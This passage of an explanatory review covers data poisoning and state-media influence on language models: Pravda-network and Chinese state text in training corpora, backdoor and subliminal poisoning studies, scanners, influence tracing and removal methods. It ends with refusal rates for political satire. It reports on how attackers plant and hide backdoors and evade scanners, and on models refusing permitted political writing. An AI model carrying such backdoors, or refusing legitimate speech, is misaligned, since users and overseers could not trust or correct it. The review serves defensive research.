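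The RT result is the best evidence that state propaganda has entered a major model's training data, but it is less clear how it got there. Deduplication should have removed most of the 17 archived copies of the page, so Llama may have memorised the article partly from other sites that reprinted it. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model would present its claims as true. A chatbot built on Llama might recite the biolabs article and still explain what is wrong with it, but DFRLab didn't test this.

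Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, as DFRLab suggests. But models rarely recite text that they have seen only once or twice, so Llama may have been trained on the pages without being able to reproduce them. The test detects only memorised text, so it can't show that the pages were absent from the training data.

DFRLab showed that the Pravda network's articles are in an archive from which many developers take their data, although it announced more broadly that training data "has already been compromised". The Llama test can't show what happened to models trained later, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the archive held more than a handful of the network's English articles. Neither this audit nor the chatbot audits shows that Pravda articles in training data have changed the answers of a leading model. Such an effect is plausible. *State media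 control influences large language models*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that extra training on Chinese state-scripted news made an open model more favourable to China's leaders, though that experiment used a concentrated dose of such news.

One way to measure the effect would be to train two models, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare their answers with search turned off. A Latvian company has trained a model without the articles, but not one with them for comparison. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, report removing sites banned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from the training data for a model covering 34 European languages. They still found pro-Kremlin material in what was left, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and dropped the groups about geopolitics, history,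 war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian text. They reasoned that Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, so the web pages mostly give the state's view.

The team couldn't afford to train a second model on the unfiltered data and hasn't tested the finished one for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter worked. The researchers acknowledge that filtering may have removed cultural nuance found in places such as Russian forums. They cite NewsGuard's figure of one third as a reason for filtering, but if most of the answers behind that figure came from search, cleaner training data would have prevented few of them.

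### Whether only retraining can repair a model

DFRLab argues that training data is the more serious target because the damage is permanent. A company can block a propaganda site from search, but once the text has affected a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". That claim is too strong for slanted answers, since ordinary post-training removed most of the planted preference from the largest model in the brand preference experiments.

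In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) provide indirect evidence on Kremlin narratives. They compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. They asked all four about ten disputed subjects, such as Crimea and the killings in Bucha, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The models ran without search or system prompts, so the study tested the weights directly, unlike the chatbot audits. The four models responded differently, so developers can change how a model handles propaganda without training a new one from scratch.

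The direction of the change isn't always predictable, however. A model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the one adapted for Russians rejected it most firmly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the mix of training text, its languages and the form of the question mattered more than the culture a model was adapted for. A developer who fine-tunes a model to remove propaganda would therefore have to test it afterwards in every language its users speak.

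DFRLab's claim is more persuasive for hidden backdoors. The strongest backdoor in the agent experiments survived every stage of post-training, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the backdoor is gone. Even then, retraining would help only if the developer first found the poisoned text and removed it from the corpus, because otherwise the new model would learn the same backdoor.

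### Press releases and protests

Companies also have a reason to get text into models, and the press releases in DFRLab's audit show that they can succeed. Glassbridge's sites publish releases for paying customers on pages that load without a script. Llama reliably supplied one company's phone number and web address when given its name. It also completed a release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. PR Newswire, a large distribution service, had carried the same release, so Llama may not have learned it from Glassbridge, but either way it learned text that a customer had paid to distribute.

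This is weak evidence of commercial influence. Companies have always used press releases to publicize their names and phone numbers, so the customers may not have had AI in mind. A model that recites a company's phone number also doesn't necessarily recommend the company. To show that such releases affect recommendations, researchers would have to compare the model's answers about the company with those of a model not trained on the releases.

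Some site owners feed junk to AI crawlers in protest, because the crawlers overload their servers or take their work without permission. Crawler traps such as Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, generate endless pages of nonsense that link only to one another, so a crawler can waste hours there. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain urged site owners to serve crawlers text intended to damage the models trained on it, including computer code with subtle mistakes.

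Wasting a crawler's time is much easier than damaging a model. A page from a trap is entirely nonsense, which developers' filters are designed to detect. Faulty code is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary code, and a developer would have to run it or read it closely to find the mistakes.

The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this kind of protest either. Those documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas random nonsense and unrelated bugs don't reinforce one another. Protesters would have to rely on general damage to the model's quality, and the amount of damage depends on the poison's share of the corpus. For poison to make up even 0.1% of Dolma 3's final mixture, they would need to get about 6 million pages of 1,000 tokens each past the filters.

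Junk text from traps may also be absent from the corpora that outsiders can inspect. A site owner can use robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay out of a trap. Common Crawl's crawler obeys such instructions, so the junk wouldn't enter its archive or the open corpora built from it. Any effect would be limited to companies whose crawlers ignore robots.txt, and those companies rarely publish their training data.

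## Finding and removing poison

After collecting web text, a developer can look for poison in the text itself, in the way training changed the model, in the finished model and in its answers. Poison is easiest to remove from the text, because deleting a document before training takes almost no effort, while undoing its effect afterwards may take a new training run. But searches of the text work much better on poison that looks odd than on poison that reads like ordinary writing.

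### Searching the text

Developers can block a whole domain with almost no effort once someone has identified it as a source of poison. This helps against known propaganda sites, although TildeOpen's developers still found pro-Kremlin material after blocking the Pravda network. Blocking a respectable site to remove poisoned comments would also remove its articles.

Removing duplicates catches only repeated poison. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents to their test, it did not change how many planted comments survived, presumably because each comment sat under a different article. An attacker can also vary the poison. Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs from combinations of 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles, enough for 500,000 different documents.

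Quality classifiers score a page by how closely it resembles good writing, whether or not it is true. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a planted comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, with a quality score almost 300 times the minimum for its topic.

Gibberish is easy to detect, even without knowledge of the attack, because any language model assigns very low probabilities to random tokens. Developers can find imitation chat transcripts by searching for speaker labels. A false claim in fluent prose has neither of these signs, so detecting it requires checking the facts. Fact-checking may still miss a slanted opinion, which may contain no false statements.

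Hu and colleagues argue that filters would find little to flag in their prose documents, especially when the trigger is an ordinary file path. However, all of those documents contained the same command with the same web address. If a developer counted addresses across the corpus, half a million mentions of an otherwise unknown address would stand out, though 2,500 would be easier to miss. Counting addresses may not catch poison that promotes a brand, because it doesn't need any fixed string.

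In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting pages with a language model left about two thirds of the product claims in place, but only 34.3% of the rewritten pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer layout. Unlabelled claims hardly affected the largest models after post-training, so a claim that loses its layout may lose much of its influence, and rewriting may help more than the two-thirds figure suggests.

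Some poison can survive even when the developer knows exactly how the attacker made it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They discarded every answer that mentioned the target or in which a second model detected any fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like harmless examples of brevity, but other models fine-tuned on them named the target when asked for their favourites. With a dataset aimed at Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded in 74% of tests on one version of Llama, and in none on a copy trained on clean answers.

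In the same study, a language-model judge and a check for unusually frequent words both stopped ordinary poison. None of the 11 defences tested on text reliably stopped subtle poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack or another model paraphrased every answer. But the poison was in fine-tuning data, and in most experiments every example was poisoned. The effect also depended on the poison's share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone posting on the web controls only a tiny share of a pretraining corpus, so the attack is mainly a danger to developers who take fine-tuning data from strangers.

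### What false alarms cost

Poison is so rare that even a very good detector will be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents:

| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 225 | 25 |
| Clean | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged document is really poisoned is

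$$\frac{225}{225 + 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.02\%$$

or about one in 4,400. At a minute per document, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read the flagged pile. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls expert screening of whole training sets impractical, and here even the flagged documents are too many.

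A developer who deletes everything flagged loses one clean document in a thousand. That is a small loss compared with the roughly two thirds of deduplicated web documents that Dolma 3 leaves out. The loss might not be spread evenly, though. If the detector flags strange strings, the clean documents lost would mostly be computer code, logs and text in unusual dialects.

Deletion would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who expected the filter could plant more. If a detector catches a share $r$ of the poison, the attacker needs

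$$N = \frac{250}{1-r}$$

documents to have 250 left. That is 2,500 if the detector catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. By Graf and colleagues' estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 successes, the attacker would have to try 1.9 million pages in the first case and 19 million in the second. Hu and colleagues say that filters need to catch almost all of the poison, but an imperfect one can still make an attack far more expensive.

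A second detector could make human review possible. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would cut the million false alarms to about 1,000 while still flagging about 200 of the poisoned documents. One person could read those in three days. The gain would probably be smaller, because two detectors are likely to wrongly flag the same unusual pages.

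### Tracing an answer to its sources

If a model's answers start to include the claim that the Mill Lane bridge is closed, its developer may want to find the training documents that caused it. Searching the corpus for the same words is quick but misses paraphrases. Influence estimation instead approximates how much each training document contributed to the answer.

The method compares gradients, as the designers of the *Winter Soldier* poison did. Training on a document $d$ moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, against the document's gradient. The penalty for the answer $a$ therefore changes by approximately

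$$\Delta L(a) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(d)\cdot\nabla L(a)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document lowered the penalty and made the answer more likely. If they are unrelated, the document made almost no difference. The developer compares the gradients for each document, preferably using copies of the model saved at several points in training, and ranks the documents by total influence.

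Calculating a document's gradient takes about as much computing as training on it once, so scoring an entire corpus would take about as much as pretraining. A developer can reduce the computing by scoring only a shortlist from a text search, but will miss any documents the search missed. The formula also doesn't account for how later training strengthened or erased each document's effect. And the ranking measures influence rather than malice, so an article that quotes the false story about the bridge to correct it could rank near the top.

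In principle, influence estimation should find even the indirect poison that Bouaziz and colleagues designed, which a word search would miss. But the developer must first see a bad answer to trace, so the method doesn't help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

Tracing takes much less computation for documents a chatbot has just retrieved, because there are only a few of them. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to find the words in each retrieved document that most affect the model's prediction. If the same influential words recur across several documents, the method flags the collection as poisoned, and those words can reveal the answer the attacker wanted. The method can't identify the source of anything the model learned in training.

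### Scanning a finished model

Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger by brute force is impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> strings of three tokens, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take more than 30,000 years.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, and prompting them with the markers from their chat template can make them output fragments of what they were trained on. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the research paper on the scanner, reports that these fragments often include complete poisoned examples. The scanner picks out suspicious strings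 from the fragments and tests how the model reacts to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its next words unusually predictable.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In some models a single token is enough, which reduces the search from 10<sup>15</sup> strings to 100,000. Scanning requires many runs of the model but no extra training. It also requires the model's files, so outsiders can't scan a commercial chatbot.

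*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code, a harder case because the response varies. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

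These results may not apply to poison from the web. Microsoft's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning models, and a model may be able to recite much less from a few hundred web pages scattered through trillions of tokens. Memorisation also varies among fine-tuned models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of it in a model whose backdoor responds to a subject and tone instead of a fixed string.

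Their own method compares the suspect model with an imitation. They train a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the imitation never learns it. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal signals differ most.

One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, and its ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The team included some prompts close to the triggers because it expected any large collection to contain them, so a defender whose collection had none might find nothing.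 The method needs only about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

Attackers can adapt to scanners too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights of fine-tuned models, without running them, in all 14 ordinary cases. When the attacker arranged the training to avoid the scan, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the backdoor was no weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues found that an attacker who knew their method couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but they tested only one natural strategy, so another might work.

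*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it. A search for all of them would produce many false alarms, which is a serious problem for methods that report anything unusual. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's results, at least where the attacker made no effort to hide the backdoor.

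Knowing how a backdoored model misbehaves may not be enough to find what triggers the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger, such as a prompt that gives a certain year. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean text is the easiest remedy to apply, but it is unreliable. It slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor but left Hu and colleagues' strongest agent backdoor intact. A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, can work better. A developer disturbs the model's internal signals to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, without needing to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved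 backdoor removal in the models tested.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular behaviour from a model, which is difficult when the developer doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant new backdoors with known triggers in the suspect model. They observed that the new backdoors and the unknown one came to have similar internal representations. They then train the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which is meant to remove the unknown backdoor as well. The method depends on that similarity, which an attacker might try to prevent.

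A developer could also disable a backdoor by switching off the internal features that control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed trigger changes the language from English to French or German. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't always control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. The researchers used known triggers to find the features, so this is a way to disable a backdoor that someone has already found.

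Such signals may be harder to find without the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers had deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, a trigger that switches the model from English to French. A test for the language being processed still indicated English through most of the model's later layers, so a defender watching for early signs of French would have missed the switch.

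### Checking what the model does

A company that can't be sure its model is free of poison can still limit what the model does. Hu and colleagues recommend this for agents, because a backdoored agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever the trigger was. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only certain commands, or require a person to approve risky ones. These measures would also stop mistakes unrelated to poison. But they slow the agent's work, because they can hold up ordinary commands, such as downloading and running a script to install software.

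Answers are harder to check than commands because any sentence could be wrong. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a paper from NYU Langone, describes a way to check medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical terms. The graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which a program had extracted from medical papers.

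GPT-4 first breaks each answer into triplets of a subject, a relationship and an object. A second model then matches the wording to the graph's terms, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain a triplet, the check flags the answer as potentially harmful. For negative statements, the program reverses the verdict. It accepts the claim that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, for example, because "aspirin may treat haemorrhagic stroke" isn't in the graph.

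The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Combined with the overall accuracy of 78.1% in the study's supplement, these figures imply the following results per 1,000 test passages:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 |

The check also flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. These false alarms barely affect the headline figures because more than 70% of the test passages were harmful. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the check would give about 46 correct warnings and 536 false ones per 1,000 answers. A better model might write sentences that are easier to match, but the check would still need a much lower false-alarm rate before a hospital could rely on it.

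Most of the errors seem to come from turning prose into triplets and from gaps in the graph. When the researchers took triplets straight from the graph and shuffled some to make false ones, the check was right 99.4% of the time. The check accepted only about 11% of harmless statements when it used another database, the US government's Unified Medical Language System, which lacks even a link between appendicitis and appendectomy.

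The researchers also tried simpler measures on the poisoned models. They told one model to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from medical papers, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had not learned to follow instructions, and a chatbot that has might respond better.

A knowledge graph works best for stable facts that fit into a triplet, such as which drug treats which disease. Many medical claims depend on the dose, the patient's age or the strength of the evidence, which a simple triplet leaves out. Outside medicine, a graph would need constant updates to show whether the Mill Lane bridge is open today, and it couldn't be used to settle which of two car brands is better. An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every triplet in it is true.

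The trusted source may itself contain poison. Yang, Xu and colleagues found in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that a single false abstract written by a language model could corrupt a medical knowledge graph built from published papers. A developer who uses such a graph to check answers therefore also has to check the papers it is built from.

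## State-controlled media in models built abroad

A government can affect what an AI company's models say without regulating the company. It can fill the web with its own text and remove text it dislikes, and developers abroad then train on what remains. The best evidence comes from China, which controls its media tightly and in ways that researchers can trace. Models made in China have to follow Chinese rules, but most of the models in these studies are American.

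### What censorship removes

The effect of removing text is hard to measure because nobody has a copy of what people would have written without censorship. As the closest available substitute, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares two Chinese-language encyclopedias. The Chinese government has blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Its rival, Baidu Baike, is available in China and had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews edits before publishing them, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on Wu'erkaixi, a well-known activist, the site returned an error.

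Blocking a site can also reduce what people outside the country write. When China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, even contributors who could still reach the site wrote less because they had lost much of their audience, according to earlier research. This left developers everywhere with less uncensored Chinese text to train on.

Yang and Roberts compared the encyclopedias using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They took embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. For a word $t$, such as "democracy", they measured how much closer it was to a set of positive words $A$ than to a set of negative words $B$:

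$$s(t) = \text{mean}_{p \in A}\cos(t,p) - \text{mean}_{q \in B}\cos(t,q)$$

If "democracy" has an average cosine of 0.3 with the positive words and 0.2 with the negative ones, it scores 0.1. Yang and Roberts did this for groups of related words and divided the difference between the two encyclopedias by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Negative numbers mean that the words had worse associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia:

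| Subject | "Stability" and "prosperity" versus "chaos" and "decline" | General positive versus negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike associated freedom and protest with chaos, a theme of party propaganda, but not with negative words in general. The results for dissidents and other denounced figures contradict each other. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about these people for the embeddings to form clear associations. Two thirds of the 18 figures they checked had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, although Wikipedia is much smaller. Censorship can therefore leave a model with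 hardly any information about a person rather than with negative associations.

Yang and Roberts also trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only which encyclopedia the embeddings came from. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopedia, but the mistakes differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the programs rated headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively. One program gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. More accurate programs were less affected. For headlines about freedom, the difference between encyclopedias was about a third as large in the most accurate of the three designs as in the simplest.

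Yang and Roberts say they can't separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Baidu Baike's contributors may hold different views from Wikipedia's. Embeddings are also far simpler than language models, which may learn from both encyclopedias and many other sources.

### State text in web data

Yang and Roberts later joined Hannah Waight and others in studying how a state adds text to training data. Their six studies, which CSMaP helped produce, appeared together in *Nature* in 2026. They examine state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government scripts or selects, regardless of which outlet publishes it. The team combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

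The team looked for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, by comparing sequences of five words. Two texts counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2. For example, two articles that each contain 500 different sequences and have 100 in common would just qualify:

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{500 \times 500}} = 0.2$$

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was higher, between 3.28% and 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

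The matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to one, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts state wording on any site and Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state text was still 12 times as common.

Blocking state websites would remove little of this text, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

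Most matching documents share only some passages with a scripted article, and Chinese officials and journalists use many set phrases, so texts could overlap without copying. To check the similarity threshold, two research assistants read pairs of texts with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, the texts copied from each other or from a common source. The other put the figure at 95%.

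OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether their models had memorised state text. It chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. It gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether their endings were close to the real ones. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages no more often. The state phrases were less predictable, so the models probably weren't just guessing stock expressions.

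These percentages are good evidence that the companies trained their models on text containing the state's wording. They don't show how much state media the models learned from, because the team deliberately chose phrases that models were likely to memorise. They also don't show which websites the phrases came from.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test how such text affects a model, the team gave Meta's Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on Chinese documents. Llama 2's original training data included very little Chinese, so it probably contained almost no Chinese state media. The team trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other news from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length, and a third on general Chinese web pages of similar length. All the copies then received the same post-training in English.

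The team asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answers as more favourable about half the time. It picked them almost 80% of the time for the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles, the smallest number tested. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

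When researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on web pages both answered that it is. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The scripted and unscripted news covered similar events, so the difference between those two copies shows that the scripting itself matters. However, the experiment included no independent Chinese-language journalism about the same events, and the web pages can't substitute for it because they weren't matched by topic. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the shift came from state control and how much from training on political news in Chinese.

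The extra training also came late, when text tends to have more influence, and used only scripted news. In a commercial model's training data, such news is scattered among trillions of tokens. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they describe the result only as a plausible mechanism because they don't know how companies train their models.

Training on Chinese news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. English answers changed somewhat too. If companies have trained on the same kind of news, their models should be more favourable to China's government when answering in Chinese than in English.

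### The same question in Chinese and English

The team tested this prediction by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. To hide the original language of each answer, the team translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question.

They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. If translation or the model's style in Chinese made every answer sound warmer, the second figure should also have been high.

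The team then used models as judges to compare more systems:

| Model, as of early 2024 | Answer to the Chinese prompt judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was larger in each company's stronger model. For several models, answers to Chinese prompts were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The Chinese state's own line on China and its allies explains the warmer answers about both China and North Korea, while Chinese writers' national pride might explain only those about China.

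Questions from real users gave similar results. These were 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a wider sample of political conversations in Chinese, half of the users wanted text for school essays or work, so some of the slant may end up in documents whose readers don't know a chatbot helped write them.

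### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, the team chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Web text in Arabic or Spanish would be hard to link to one government because many countries speak those languages. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

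Where the press was less free, the models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the local language.

The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models weren't simply more positive about all governments in those languages. Using Spanish instead of English as the comparison language made little difference to the results. Using Chinese also made little difference, except for Claude Sonnet.

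This study still shows only a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in much more than press freedom. Some of the languages also have little text online, and a model trained on little text in a language may give blander answers about the government of the country where it is spoken. Asking about other countries wouldn't detect this problem if the model had learned about those countries mostly from English text.

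### How strong the causal claim is

The *Nature* paper's title states that state media control influences language models. The paper acknowledges that no single study proves this, but argues that it is the best explanation for all six results together. The Llama experiment establishes cause and effect, but only in a small model under artificial conditions. Nobody outside the companies can test the claim directly in the commercial models people use, because that would require changing the models' training data.

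Two other factors could contribute to the gaps between languages in the commercial models. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of their government than people who write about it in English, even when nobody scripts their words. Companies may also do less post-training in Chinese, or do it differently, so that a model's balanced style doesn't fully carry over. Neither factor explains why scripted news had a stronger effect on Llama than other state news.

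Using models as judges adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so each may have shared the slant of the answers it judged. But the human readers had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, and correcting the model judges' Chinese results with a sample of human labels made little difference. The team also tried different judges for the 37 countries, but the human labels covered only the comparison between Chinese and English.

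The percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A model that added one polite phrase to every Chinese answer could score as high as one that denied the government's abuses.

Most of the tests of commercial models were run between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that companies have since replaced. On its project website, CSMaP's team reports that it replicated the memorisation tests, the comparison of Chinese with English and the study of 37 countries on the newest models available at publication. This makes it less likely that the pattern was specific to GPT-3.5, but it doesn't establish the cause, because the newer tests also examine only what the models write.

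State media can influence models without anyone intending it. Chinese officials were scripting newspapers for human readers long before developers began collecting the text. The team believes that the influence so far has been unintentional. If so, it isn't data poisoning, which the Pravda network's operators may be attempting. But governments now have a reason to publish text aimed at influencing models.

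A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before answering it. Users would then get the same answer in both languages, but the state's text would still be in the training data and might still influence the answers, since the scripted news also shifted Llama's answers in English.

### One language in two scripts

Comparing Chinese prompts with English ones always involves translation. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, largely avoided this problem by comparing prompts in simplified characters, the main script in mainland China, with prompts in traditional characters, the main script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but the model receives different characters and may draw on different training text.

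Researchers asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a control. When they asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified Chinese characters, the answer described farming, music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. The answer in traditional characters described surveillance, camps and genocide.

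The overall results were less consistent than this example. Ahmed and colleagues used four measures, and when they prompted the models in Chinese, the number of models showing evidence of bias varied:

| Measure | Models with evidence of bias |
|---|---|
| Difference in how often the model refused | 6 of 7 |
| Less opinionated answers in simplified characters | 4 of 7 |
| Simplified answers more like censored text | 4 of 7 |
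| Weaker word associations in simplified answers | 3 of 7 |

The difference in refusals is the strongest result in the table but also the hardest to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues counted any significant difference between simplified and traditional characters as potential evidence of bias, regardless of which script had more refusals. Five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters, the opposite of what one would expect from training on censored text. Sexual subjects caused the most refusals, so many of the refusals probably had more to do with safety training than with Chinese politics.

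For the third measure, the team trained a program to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. The program also distinguished Chinese state media news from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* with 91% accuracy, so it wasn't relying only on encyclopedic style. But those outlets differ in viewpoint and readership as well as censorship. A Taiwanese writer may criticise Beijing more than a mainland writer would, even if neither faced censorship.

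The evidence about training data is firmer. Ahmed and colleagues looked for 326 Chinese government and state media sites in Common Crawl and found 325. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also gives some support to their comparison of scripts. In its tests of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Chinese propaganda bias was uncommon but appeared more often in simplified characters (4.83% of answers) than in traditional characters (1.58%).

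### Refusing to criticise governments

A model can also limit political speech by declining to write it. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked each of ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The test covered five places that prosecute such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

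The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the freer ones, but the averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
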